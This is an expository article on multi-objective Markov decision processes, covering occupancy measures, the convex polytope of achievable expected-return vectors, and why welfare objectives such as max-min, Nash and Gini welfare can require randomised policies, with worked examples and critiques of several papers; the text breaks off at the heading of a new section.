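# Achievable expected-return vectors and why nonlinear objectives can require randomised policies

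## Expected-return vectors and the set that policies can achieve

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions under uncertainty. At each step an agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. The textbook problem has a single reward function, and the task is to find a policy, a complete rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Many practical problems have several reward functions, one for each goal or each person affected by the decisions. A policy's expected-return vector lists its expected total reward under each function.

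When there are finitely many states and actions, the expected-return vectors that policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a polygon or a cube. Every corner can be achieved by a policy that never randomises. Some corner always maximises a weighted sum of the returns, so this objective doesn't require randomisation. A nonlinear objective may require it. For example, maximising the smaller of two returns may require a point between the corners, which a policy may have to randomise to reach.

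### States, policies and returns

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of then moving to state s′. The definition contains one restrictive assumption, the Markov property, under which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

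In the most general case, a policy may depend on the whole history of states and actions and may choose its next action at random. A stationary randomised policy depends only on the current state s, and draws a new action from a fixed distribution π(a | s) each time it visits s. A deterministic policy never randomises, so a deterministic stationary policy assigns one fixed action to each state.

Rewards may keep arriving for ever, and an infinite sum of them could diverge. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter. The expected discounted return of a policy π is

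J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The other common criterion is the long-run average reward per step. Most of what follows holds for both criteria, but the average requires an extra assumption, given below.

A model with several objectives has the same states, actions and transitions as a model with one, but it has several reward functions r₁, …, r_K. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the examples of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive, and a self-driving car that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort. A policy has an expected return for each reward function, and these returns form the vector J = (J₁, …, J_K). The achievable set consists of every vector J that some policy produces.

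### Occupancy measures and flow constraints

Policies are awkward objects to do geometry with, especially those that depend on history. The standard trick is to describe a policy by how it spends its time. Its occupancy measure d gives every state-action pair the discounted share of time that the policy spends on it:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1 over all steps, so the shares d(s, a) add up to 1 as well. (Some authors leave out the factor 1 − γ, which changes the scale and nothing else.)

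Returns are easy to read off from these shares. Rather than following the rewards step by step, one can multiply the time spent on each pair by what that pair pays, and add up:

Jᵢ = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s, a) rᵢ(s, a), with the sum over all state-action pairs.

*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding identity for both the discounted and the average criterion. The formula is linear in d, so if one occupancy measure is the average of two others, each of its K returns is the average of theirs. J depends on the policy only through d, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected-return vector.

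Plenty of lists of shares belong to no policy at all, since a policy cannot spend time in a state that it never enters. Write d(s) for the total share of state s, summed over actions, and μ(s) for the probability that the process starts there. Every occupancy measure satisfies the flow constraints, one for each state:

d(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ d(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), with the sum over all pairs (s′, a′).

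The discounted time spent in a state equals the contribution from starting there plus the discount factor times the discounted time that flows in from the previous step. The constraints follow from splitting the sum that defines d into step 0 and all later steps.

A two-state process makes this concrete. State 1 offers two actions, "stay" and "go". Going leads with certainty to state 2, which is absorbing: the process remains there for ever. The start is state 1 and the discount factor is 0.5. An occupancy measure has three entries here, the shares of "stay", of "go" and of state 2. A policy that always stays has the occupancy measure (1, 0, 0). A policy that goes at once spends step 0, which has weight 1/2, on "go" and all later steps, whose weights also total 1/2, in state 2. That makes (0, 1/2, 1/2). The flow constraints are

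stay + go = 1/2 + 1/2 · stay,

state 2 = 1/2 · go + 1/2 · state 2,

and they boil down to two conditions: the share of state 2 equals the share of "go", and "stay" plus twice "go" equals 1. The solutions with no negative entries are exactly the points on the line segment from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1/2, 1/2).

### Why a policy that uses history has a stationary match

With discounting, policies with memory can't reach any expected-return vector that stationary randomised policies can't, because every policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary randomised policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the full proof, which is short enough to include here.

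Take any policy, with whatever dependence on history, and let d be its occupancy measure. Define a stationary policy by

π′(a | s) = d(s, a) / d(s)

wherever d(s) is positive, and choose any distribution in states that the original policy never visits. In words, π′ takes each action in a state as often as the original policy did there, on discounted average over all its visits.

Next, rewrite the flow constraints with this definition. Since d(s′, a′) = d(s′) π′(a′ | s′), the constraint for state s becomes

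d(s) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ d(s′) P′(s | s′),

where the sum runs over states and P′(s | s′) is the probability that π′ moves the process from s′ to s in one step. Now let d′ be the occupancy measure of π′. It satisfies the very same equations, because every policy satisfies its own flow constraints.

The equations have only one solution. Let e be the difference between any two solutions. The starting terms cancel, which leaves e(s) = γ Σ e(s′) P′(s | s′). Applying the transition probabilities cannot increase the sum of the absolute values of e, so this sum is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the sum must be zero. Hence d(s) = d′(s) in every state, and multiplying both sides by π′(a | s) gives d(s, a) = d′(s, a) for every pair.

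The Markov property carries the whole argument. If the next state could depend on older history, the flow constraints would not hold in this form. The same steps also work in reverse: start from any non-negative solution of the flow constraints, form the ratios, and the resulting stationary policy has that solution as its occupancy measure. So the constraints describe the occupancy measures completely. (Readers who look up the ratio in Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, will find an extra factor 1 − γ in front of it. It is a slip, since the action probabilities would then add up to less than 1.)

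In the two-state process, consider the policy "stay exactly once, then go". It is deterministic, but its choice in state 1 depends on whether it has already stayed. Step 0 contributes 1/2 to "stay", step 1 contributes 1/4 to "go", and the remaining 1/4 belongs to state 2. The ratio for staying in state 1 is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. A stationary policy that stays with probability 2/3 at every visit therefore has the same occupancy measure, (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Individual runs differ, since the first policy always leaves after one stay, while the second may leave at once or stay for ten steps. The achievable set contains only expected returns, which are equal for the two policies, so both give the same point in it.

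*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) gives the result for a broad class of models beyond finite ones, including models with continuous state spaces, and cites versions of the lemma going back to 1997. The result can fail without discounting. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) contains a counterexample with one state and two actions, A and B. The policy flips a fair coin to choose between A and B at the first step, then plays A forever, so it plays B half a time in expectation. No stationary policy can match this, because the expected number of times it plays B is either zero or infinite. With a discount factor of 0.5, B accounts for 1/4 of the total discounted time, and a stationary policy that plays B with probability 1/4 matches that.

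### Mixing plans is different from mixing actions

There are two natural ways to randomise a policy. A stationary randomised policy draws an action at every step. A mixture policy randomly picks a complete policy from a list at the start and follows it throughout. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, point out that finite mixtures of deterministic stationary policies are very easy to generate, since they add only one random draw before the first step.

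If a mixture policy follows plan 1 with probability α and plan 2 with probability 1 − α, its occupancy measure is α times that of plan 1 plus (1 − α) times that of plan 2. For example, a policy that chooses between "always stay" and "always go" by flipping a fair coin has the occupancy measure (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the midpoint of the segment.

A policy that stays with the same probability p at every visit reaches the midpoint when p = 2/3, not when p = 1/2. The flow constraint for state 1 is d(1) = 1/2 + 1/2 · p · d(1), so d(1) = 1/(2 − p), and the share of "stay" is p/(2 − p). The midpoint needs this share to be 1/2, which gives p = 2/3. For p = 1/2 the share is 1/3, and the full occupancy measure is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

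The discrepancy comes from the time that each plan spends in state 1, which is all of the time for "always stay" and half of it for "always go". If a fair coin chose the plan and the process is in state 1 at a random (discounted) moment, the staying plan is therefore twice as likely as the other to be the one in use. To reproduce a mixture, the action probabilities in a state have to weight each plan by the time it spends there, and averaging the probabilities directly omits that weighting. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives a closed formula for the conversion when two plans differ in a single state.

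To get return vectors from the example, let r₁ give a reward of 1 for every "stay" and r₂ a reward of 1 for every step in state 2. The expected returns are the shares divided by 1 − γ, which doubles them.

| Policy | Shares of "stay", "go" and state 2 | (J₁, J₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Always go | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) |
| Stay with probability 1/2 at each visit | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 2/3) |
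| Stay with probability 2/3 at each visit | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | (1, 1/2) |
| Fair coin at the start between the first two | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | (1, 1/2) |
| Stay once, then go | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | (1, 1/2) |

The long-run average criterion is harder to handle than the discounted one. Its occupancy measure is the undiscounted long-run share of time. Its flow constraints, which Zahavy and colleagues give alongside the discounted ones, have no starting term, so the time in each state equals the time that flows into it. Luo and Pappas assume that the process is unichain, meaning that under every stationary policy it eventually settles into the same set of states wherever it started.

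The two-state process breaks this assumption. A stationary policy that starts in state 1 and stays there with probability below 1 eventually leaves for good, so its long-run share of time in state 2 is 1. If it always stays, that share is 0. Choosing between leaving and staying with a fair coin at the start gives an expected share of 1/2, which no stationary policy can achieve. Under the average criterion, whether mixtures and stationary randomised policies are equivalent therefore depends on the structure of the process, whereas with discounting they are equivalent for every finite MDP.

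### The polytope of occupancy measures

The flow constraints are linear equations, and the only other requirement is that no share is negative. The shares add up to 1, so the set of solutions is bounded, and a bounded set defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities is a convex polytope. A face of a polytope is the set of points where some linear function reaches its maximum over the polytope, and a vertex is a face containing a single point. The faces of a cube include its flat sides, edges and corners.

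Karwowski and colleagues prove that the set of occupancy measures is the convex hull of the occupancy measures of deterministic stationary policies, that is, the set of all their weighted averages. The proof works by removing one deterministic policy at a time.

An occupancy measure d whose policy randomises somewhere can be written as a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. To find the weights, we choose a deterministic stationary policy that uses only actions to which d gives a positive share, and call its occupancy measure x. We then subtract from d the largest multiple αx that leaves no entry negative, which makes at least one positive entry of d zero. Rescaling the remainder by 1/(1 − α) gives a new occupancy measure, because d and x both satisfy the flow constraints. So d is a weighted average of x and the new measure. We repeat the step on the new measure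 until the one that remains belongs to a deterministic policy. This must happen eventually, because each step reduces the number of positive entries.

The occupancy measure of each deterministic policy is also a vertex. Suppose it were an average, with positive weights, of two other occupancy measures. Neither could put weight on an action in a state where the policy never takes it, because the average would then put weight on it too. The policies that produce the two measures would therefore take the same action as the deterministic policy in every state they visit, so both measures would equal its occupancy measure, which is a contradiction.

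For |S| states with |A| actions each, the polytope has dimension |S|(|A| − 1), one for each action beyond the first in each state. The two-state process has only one such action, so its polytope is a segment. The number of deterministic stationary policies grows much faster than the dimension. With 20 states and three actions in each, the polytope has 40 dimensions, but there are 3²⁰ deterministic stationary policies, about 3.5 billion.

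The best policy for a single reward function can be found without listing every deterministic policy. The task is to maximise the linear function Σ r(s, a) d(s, a) subject to linear constraints. This is a linear program, and efficient methods for solving linear programs have long existed. In the 20-state case, the program has 60 unknowns and 20 equations. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) credits this formulation to Manne, who published it in 1960. Requirements such as "the second return must be at least 5" are also linear in d, so each adds just one constraint to the program.

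### From occupancy measures to the achievable set

The map from d to J is linear, so it turns the polytope of achievable d into another polytope, usually one with far fewer dimensions. Because the map preserves weighted averages, the achievable set is the convex hull of the return vectors of the deterministic stationary policies. In the two-state example, it is the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 1). With infinitely many actions, the achievable set may have a curved boundary, in which case it is not a polytope.

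Every vertex of the achievable set is the expected-return vector of a deterministic stationary policy. Any occupancy measure that produces a vertex v is an average of the occupancy measures of deterministic stationary policies, so v is the same average of those policies' return vectors. A vertex cannot be an average of other points in the set, so all of these return vectors equal v.

The converse fails, as Luo and Pappas note, because a vertex of the occupancy polytope need not map to a vertex of the achievable set. The projection loses information, so several occupancy measures can map to the same return vector. Yang (2026) gives a simple example in *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning*. A dispatcher at a logistics terminal chooses among routes with two criteria, and the possible totals are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The achievable set is a square with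 the first four totals as its corners. The fifth comes from a deterministic plan but lies in the middle of the top edge. An equal mixture of the plans for (0, 2) and (2, 2) also earns (1, 2), with a different occupancy measure.

If the terminal had one more route, with a total of (1, 1), the deterministic plan that takes it would have a return vector at the centre of the square. So a policy whose return vector is away from the corners is not necessarily randomised. An objective whose best point lies inside the achievable set also does not always require randomisation, since a deterministic policy may achieve that point.

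### How many plans a mixture needs

Every achievable vector is a weighted average of the vectors of deterministic stationary policies, and Carathéodory's theorem limits how many the average needs. Any point of a polytope in K dimensions is a weighted average of at most K + 1 of its vertices. In a polygon, for example, every point lies in a triangle formed by three of the corners. With two reward functions, a mixture of at most three deterministic stationary policies can therefore produce any achievable vector, even if the process has a million states.

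The Pareto front consists of the achievable vectors that cannot improve in one component without loss in another. These vectors all lie on the boundary of the achievable set, in faces with at most K − 1 dimensions, and Luo and Pappas conclude that at most K deterministic policies suffice for them, one fewer than for achievable vectors in general. This bound covers every objective that strictly improves whenever one return improves and the others stay the same, because its best points must lie on the front.

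Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove the K + 1 bound for a much wider class of models, with general state spaces and no discounting. In place of discounting, they require the process to end in finite expected time under every policy, with a uniform limit on how slowly it may end. They also show that if the smallest face of the set of occupancy measures that contains a given measure has dimension p, then p + 1 deterministic stationary policies are enough to reproduce that measure.

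Their paper also states the converse, that a mixture of p + 1 such policies always lies on a face of dimension at most p, but this is not true in general. Take a process that starts in one of two states with equal probability, where each state has two actions and every action ends the process. The occupancy measures form a square. Its centre is the midpoint between two opposite corners, so a mixture of two policies reaches it, but the smallest face that contains it is the whole square, which has dimension 2. The dimension of the face therefore sets only an upper limit on the number of policies needed.

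### Weighted sums always have a deterministic optimum

The most common way to handle several rewards is linear scalarisation, which means choosing weights w₁, …, w_K and maximising w₁J₁ + … + w_K J_K. This sum is the expected return for the single reward function w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K, so the problem is an ordinary MDP. The points of a polytope that maximise a linear function form a face, and every face contains at least one vertex. Each vertex of the achievable set is the expected-return vector of a deterministic stationary policy, so for any weights, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

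In the two-state example, "always stay" is worth 2w₁ and "always go" is worth w₂. Staying is better with equal weights, and going is better with weights (1, 3). With weights (1, 2), both are worth 2, and so is every other policy, including the randomised ones. Randomising can match the best deterministic policy here but cannot beat it.

A point between the vertices can maximise a weighted sum only through such a tie. Yang shows that each vertex is the unique best point for some choice of weights. No weights do this for any other point. For example, the weights (1, 2) make the vector (1, 1/2) optimal, but they make every other point on the segment optimal too, so an algorithm that maximises the weighted sum may return (2, 0) instead.

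Zahavy and colleagues use the same observation to show that some objectives cannot be written as a reward function. Their example is entropy, −Σ d(s, a) log d(s, a), which is highest when time is spread evenly over all state-action pairs. In the two-state process the unique maximum is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which belongs to the policy that stays with probability 1/2. No deterministic policy achieves it, even with memory. Such a policy can only stay a fixed number of times and then go, or never go, so the share of "stay" can be 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on up to 1, but never 1/3.

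## Two recipients and one decision: when a lottery beats every fixed choice

Randomising can be worthwhile even in a process with one state and one decision. The agent chooses among three options that give rewards to two recipients. Option A gives 10 to the first recipient and nothing to the second, written (10, 0). Option B gives (0, 10), and option C gives both recipients the same amount, t. Because the agent chooses only once, a mixture policy and a stationary randomised policy are equivalent, and each is a lottery over A, B and C.

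Suppose first that t = 4 and that the objective is the smaller of the two expected returns. A and B score 0, and C scores 4. A fair coin toss between A and B gives each recipient 5 in expectation, so it scores 5 and beats all three options. The coin toss is also best if the objective is the product of the two expected returns, where it scores 25 and C scores 16.

When t = 6, choosing C for certain is better than any lottery that puts weight on A or B. C gives a total return of 12, while A and B give 10 each, so any such lottery has an expected total below 12. Its smaller expected return is therefore below 6 and the product of its expected returns is below 36, compared with 6 and 36 for C.

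At t = 5, C = (5, 5) lies halfway between A and B, so choosing C and tossing the coin give the same expected-return vector, and the result is a draw. C isn't a vertex here because the achievable set is the segment from A to B. At t = 4, where C loses, it is a vertex, the corner of the triangle ABC closest to the origin. Being a vertex therefore doesn't determine whether an option can win.

All these scores use expected returns, but each toss leaves one recipient with nothing. The later case of one good and two claimants is about whether that outcome should count.

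### An exact test

Let D be the set of return vectors that deterministic policies achieve, and let P be its convex hull, which is the achievable set. A continuous objective f requires randomness exactly when its maximum over P is greater than its maximum over D. The maximum over P is never smaller, since P contains D. If the two maxima are equal, some deterministic policy is optimal, though a lottery may also be optimal.

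The difference between the two maxima is the gain from allowing randomisation. In the example, with the minimum as the objective, this gain is 5 − t for t between 0 and 5, and zero for any larger t. In processes with many steps, D also depends on whether deterministic policies may use memory, as in the case of taking turns.

P has infinitely many points, but for a concave f with a gradient there is no need to search through them. Take the best vector v in D and compute the gradient g of f at v, the list of rates at which f rises with each return. Then use these rates as the weights of an ordinary weighted sum. If some deterministic policy has a higher weighted sum than v, mixing a little of that policy into v raises f, so f requires randomness. If no deterministic policy does, v is the best point in all of P. The reason is that a concave function never rises above its tangent plane:

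f(J) ≤ f(v) + g · (J − v),

and the last term is zero or negative for every J in P.

For the product, it is easier to use the sum of the logarithms, which is concave and has the same maximisers. Its gradient at (4, 4) is (1/4, 1/4). With these weights C scores 2 and A scores 2.5, so a lottery can improve on C. At (6, 6) the weights are 1/6 each, C again scores 2, and A and B score only about 1.67, so C is optimal. (The minimum has no gradient where the two returns are equal, so this shortcut doesn't cover it directly.)

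### Objectives that never need chance

An objective is convex if its value at an average of two points is at most the average of its values at those points. Concavity reverses this inequality. Quasi-convexity is weaker than convexity and requires only that the value at the average be at most the larger of the two values. Either convexity or quasi-convexity guarantees that a vertex is optimal.

To see why, write any point J in P as a weighted average of vertices. Build this average one vertex at a time, at each step taking a weighted average of the point reached so far and the next vertex. Because f is quasi-convex, its value at each step is at most its highest value among the vertices used. So f(J) is at most the value of f at the best vertex, and a deterministic stationary policy achieves that vertex.

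The larger of the two returns and the sum of their squares are both convex objectives. Objectives of this sort are higher for extreme returns, which averaging removes. At t = 4, the sum of squares is 100 for option A but only 50 for the coin toss.

Some concave objectives don't need a lottery either. The function log(1 + J₁ + J₂) is concave, but it is an increasing function of the total J₁ + J₂, so it is also quasi-convex and has an optimum at a vertex. For a concave objective, a lottery scores at least the average of its options' scores, but it is only worth using if it beats the best fixed choice, which is a much stronger requirement.

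### At most K policies in the mixture

Most objectives proposed for several recipients increase when any one return increases. Luo and Pappas prove that if f strictly increases in every return, its optimum lies on the Pareto front. If an optimal J were not on the front, some achievable vector would be at least as high in every return and higher in one, so it would have a greater f and J would not be optimal. By the earlier bound for points on the front, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies is therefore enough to achieve the optimum. Each of these policies is also on the front, because a point on the front maximises some weighted sum of returns with positive weights, and the vertices that average to it must all maximise the same sum.

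No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose there are K recipients and K options, and each option gives 10 to a different recipient. A lottery that omits any option leaves someone with an expected return of zero, so the minimum and the product of the expected returns are both zero. An even lottery over all K options gives everyone an expected return of 10/K.

The minimum is not strictly increasing, since (5, 5) and (5, 7) have the same minimum, so optimal points can lie off the front. But raising a return never lowers the minimum, so we can move from any optimal point up to the front and stay optimal. At least one optimal mixture therefore satisfies the bound of K.

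The bound can fail when more is not always better. Suppose a planner with t = 4 wants each recipient to receive 4.5, and minimises the distance to the target vector (4.5, 4.5). This target is inside the triangle ABC, so the best lottery reaches it exactly. The only lottery that does so puts probability 1/2 on C and 1/4 on each of A and B. The optimum is in the interior of the achievable set and needs three policies for two objectives.

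### Max-min, Nash and Gini welfare

A welfare function scores a vector of returns by how good it is for all recipients together. Max-min welfare is the smallest return. Nash welfare is the product of the returns or, for positive returns, the sum of their logarithms. The generalised Gini welfare function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and then takes a weighted sum,

w₁ J₍₁₎ + w₂ J₍₂₎ + … + w_K J₍K₎,

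where J₍₁₎ is the lowest return and the weights are positive, decrease from left to right and add up to 1.

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, choose the Gini function because it satisfies three requirements. It rises with a Pareto improvement and with a transfer from a better-off recipient to a worse-off one, and it stays the same when recipients swap returns. It becomes max-min welfare when all the weight is on the lowest return, and the average when the weights are equal.

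Another family, alpha-fairness, sums J^(1 − α)/(1 − α) over the recipients. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses it to move between objectives with a single parameter. At α = 0 it is the total, at α = 1 it becomes the sum of logarithms, and as α grows it approaches max-min.

The best lottery can depend on which of these functions is used. Suppose the only options are A, which gives returns of (10, 0), and B, which gives (0, 5), and let p be the probability of choosing A. The expected returns are 10p and 5(1 − p). Max-min welfare is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/3. Nash welfare is 50p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2.

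The two rules respond differently to rescaling one recipient's rewards. If the first recipient's rewards all doubled, every Nash product would double too, so the best lottery under the Nash rule would stay the same. Max-min compares the returns directly, so its best lottery would put even more probability on B. Max-min therefore makes sense only if a unit of return means the same thing for both recipients.

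The value of the Gini function rises with p up to p = 1/3, while the first recipient is worse off. Beyond that point, it changes at a rate of 10w₂ − 5w₁ as p increases. If w₁ is above 2/3, this rate is negative and the optimum is p = 1/3. If w₁ is below 2/3, the optimum is p = 1, where the agent always chooses A. If w₁ is exactly 2/3, all values of p from 1/3 to 1 tie. So a Gini function can give more weight to the worse-off recipient and still have a deterministic optimum, and no choice of weights makes the even lottery, which maximises Nash welfare, the unique optimum.

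Under alpha-fairness the lottery shifts smoothly. Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 − p) = 2^(1/α − 1).

| Objective | Probability on A | Expected returns |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 1 | (10, 0) |
| Gini, weights (0.6, 0.4) | 1 | (10, 0) |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 1/2 | 2/3 | (6.67, 1.67) |
| Nash welfare | 1/2 | (5, 2.5) |
| Alpha-fairness, α = 2 | 0.41 | (4.14, 2.93) |
| Gini, weights (0.8, 0.2) | 1/3 | (3.33, 3.33) |
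| Max-min welfare | 1/3 | (3.33, 3.33) |

### The right weights can still give the wrong policy

A linear program can maximise the minimum return, even though this objective looks nonlinear. The program maximises an unknown c, subject to the flow constraints and the requirement that every return be at least c. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) starts from this program and derives its dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. The dual finds the weights that minimise the largest achievable weighted sum of returns. With A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 5), that sum is the larger of 10w₁ and 5w₂. It is smallest at the weights (1/3, 2/3), where it equals the max-min value of 10/3.

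The weights give the correct value but don't determine the policy. At (1/3, 2/3), A and B tie, as the two plans in the two-state process did, and each has a minimum of 0. Park and colleagues give an example with one state, where the agent chooses among rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. Under the dual weights of (1/2, 1/2), always choosing the first action and always choosing the second are both optimal, though each has a minimum of 0, which is worse than the minimum from always choosing (1, 1). The best stationary policy chooses each of the first two actions half the time.

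Their remedy is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over the actions. The weighted problem then has a unique solution. In the example, it puts probability 1/(2 + exp(−1/(2α))) on each of the first two actions, where α is now the size of the bonus. For α = 0.1, this is about 49.8% on each and 0.3% on (1, 1). As the bonus shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches the even lottery.

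The same tie arises with Nash welfare in an example from Kim and colleagues, where one decision has two options with returns (1, 4) and (3, 1). If the first option is chosen with probability p, the product of the expected returns is (3 − 2p)(1 + 3p), which is highest at p = 7/12. The expected returns are then about (1.83, 2.75) and their product is about 5.04, compared with 4 and 3 for the two fixed choices. The weights are the gradient of the sum of logarithms at this point, which gives the reciprocals of the expected returns, about 0.545 and 0.364. Both options score exactly 2 under these weights, so every lottery over them, including the two fixed choices, is optimal for the weighted sum.

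They study offline learning, in which the agent has only a fixed set of recorded data, and they break the tie by penalising policies whose occupancy measure strays from that data. If 70% of the recorded choices are the first option, the penalised Nash optimum puts 66.1% on it. Maximising the weighted sum with the matching weights and the same penalty also gives 66.1% as the only solution. But this kind of penalty pulls the policy towards data that contain both options, so it can produce a randomised policy even when the objective is a plain weighted sum. Randomness in a policy trained this way therefore does not prove that the welfare function required it.

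The paper also claims that strictly concave welfare makes the optimal occupancy measure unique, but it makes only the optimal expected returns unique. With A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (5, 5), choosing C maximises Nash welfare, and so does tossing a fair coin between A and B. Both give expected returns of (5, 5), but they have different occupancy measures.

### Do fair policies stay in the convex coverage set?

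The methods so far produce one policy for one welfare function. Siddique and colleagues want to learn a set of policies in advance, so that users can choose one according to their preferences. The usual choice is the convex coverage set, which contains the policies that are optimal for some weighted sum of the returns. They claim that this set always contains an optimal policy for concave welfare functions made of linear pieces, such as the Gini function.

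That depends on whether the definition allows ties. Its wording does, since it admits a solution whose weighted sum is "weakly preferred" to that of all others, but the formula next to it uses a strict inequality, which rules ties out. With the earlier vectors A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (4, 4), and Gini weights (0.8, 0.2), A and B each have a welfare of 2, C has 4, and the coin toss between A and B has 5.

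Under the strict inequality, only A and B are in the set. The coin toss maximises a weighted sum only when it ties with both of them. C never maximises one, because for any weights that add up to 1, either A or B scores at least 5 and C scores 4. The best welfare in the set is then 2, and the claim is false.

The claim is correct under the weak inequality if lotteries are allowed. The vectors with welfare above the optimum form a convex region that doesn't overlap the achievable set, so a line, or a plane in higher dimensions, separates the two. The slope of this line gives weights for which the fair optimum maximises the weighted sum. In the example the weights are equal, and every point on the segment from A to B maximises the sum, so the whole segment is in the set. The argument assumes only that welfare is concave and increasing, so welfare doesn't have to be piecewise linear.

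The correct version, however, adds little when the achievable set is a polytope. Every point on the Pareto front then maximises some weighted sum with positive weights, so the weak definition admits the entire front. The claim then means only that a fair optimum is Pareto-optimal, which already follows from the function being strictly increasing.

There is also a problem if the policies must be deterministic, as they are in two of the paper's three algorithms. C is then the fairest choice, but it is missing from the set even when ties are allowed.

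| Reading of the definition | Members of the set | Best welfare in the set | Best welfare available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict inequality, lotteries allowed | A and B | 2 | 5 |
| Weak inequality, lotteries allowed | All lotteries over A and B | 5 | 5 |
| Weak inequality, deterministic only | A and B | 2 | 4 |

The published proof doesn't distinguish these readings. For two recipients, the Gini function is the smaller of two weighted sums, one with the larger weight on the first recipient and one with the larger weight on the second. The proof shows that some policy in the set maximises one of these sums, and that the same can be done for the other. But the two policies differ. In the example they are A and B, and neither is fair. The text around the proof also describes the Gini function as a maximum of linear functions, although the formula correctly has a minimum. A maximum would be convex,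 so a vertex would be enough.

Another proposition in the paper is that some stochastic policy has at least as much welfare as the best deterministic one. This is trivially true because a deterministic policy is a stochastic policy that puts probability 1 on its choices. Only a strict inequality would show that randomising helps, and the strict inequality fails when C = (6, 6).

### Experiments on larger tasks

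All three papers also train policies on tasks too large to solve by hand. Park and colleagues compared their max-min method with two versions of deep Q-learning, a standard method that estimates each action's value with a neural network. One version maximised the average of the rewards. The other, Min-DQN, targeted the expected minimum of the realised returns, which differs from the minimum of the expected returns.

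| Task | Max-min method | Average of rewards | Min-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-Room, both returns | (0.96, 2.88) | (0.76, 2.56) | (0.64, 0.60) |
| Species conservation, both returns | (27, 38) | (4, 87) | (22, 29) |
| Traffic lights, lowest of four returns | −1455 | −2397 | −1837 |

In Four-Room, an agent collects one object of the first type and three of the second in a maze. The task has a single Pareto-optimal point, so that point is optimal for every strictly increasing objective, including the average. A lottery therefore could not have improved on the best deterministic policy, and the baseline that maximised the average must have scored lower because its learning was incomplete.

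In the other two tasks, the objectives conflict. In species conservation, the returns reflect the numbers of sea otters and the abalone they eat, and maximising the average nearly sacrifices the otters. At the simulated road junction, four times as many cars come from the north and south as from the east and west, and the returns are negative waiting times. The max-min method learned to put 73% of the total weight on north and south. When Park and colleagues switched off weight learning but kept the rest of the method, including its randomised policy, the gap between the directions widened again and the results resembled those of the baseline that used the average. Most of the gain at the junction therefore seems to come from better weights.

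Kim and colleagues tested their offline method, FairDICE, in a different four-room maze with three goals, each of which rewards a separate objective. They trained it on 300 runs of a policy that moved at random. Training for total return produced a total of 0.086 and a score of 0.50 on Jain's fairness index, which is 1 when all returns are equal and 1/3 when one of three objectives gets everything. Training for Nash welfare instead raised the index to 0.996 and lowered the total by about 5%, to 0.082. The comparison doesn't include a deterministic policy trained for Nash welfare, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement in fairness needed randomness.

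Kim and colleagues also ran FairDICE on simulated robots with continuous movements, where it had to balance objectives such as speed and energy use. The baselines were methods that take a weight vector as input. On five tasks with two objectives, they tried 30 weight vectors for each baseline, and FairDICE matched or beat the best Nash welfare that this search found. A search over weights can be competitive on these tasks, which suggests that lotteries matter less here than in the three-option example. With continuous actions the front may be curved, and a point on a curved stretch can be the only maximiser of its weighted sum, with no tie to break.

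The experiments of Siddique and colleagues come closest to testing randomness directly. They trained three versions of a fair Q-learning method on species conservation, a grid world with three kinds of resources, and an online shop that advertises seven products, with five random seeds each. The first version is deterministic, the second adds a memory of the rewards received so far, and the third also draws its actions at random. The third version had the highest Gini welfare in species conservation and the grid world. Its hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of returns a set of policies covers, was 24% higher than the second version's in species conservation and 20% higher in the grid world. In the shop it was 1% higher, a difference far smaller than the variation between seeds.

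These gains may have little to do with the lottery effect. The paper's update rule for the randomised version multiplies each action's returns by the action's probability, computes the welfare of each result, and then adds these welfare values. For the coin toss between A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 10) with Gini weights (0.8, 0.2), this gives 1 + 1 = 2, whereas the welfare of the expected returns (5, 5) is 5. An agent following this rule would rank the coin toss below C = (4, 4), which scores 4, and so would miss the benefit of randomising. Better exploration during training, which the paper also mentions, is a more likely source of the improvement.

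## A two-state problem with a minimum on one reward

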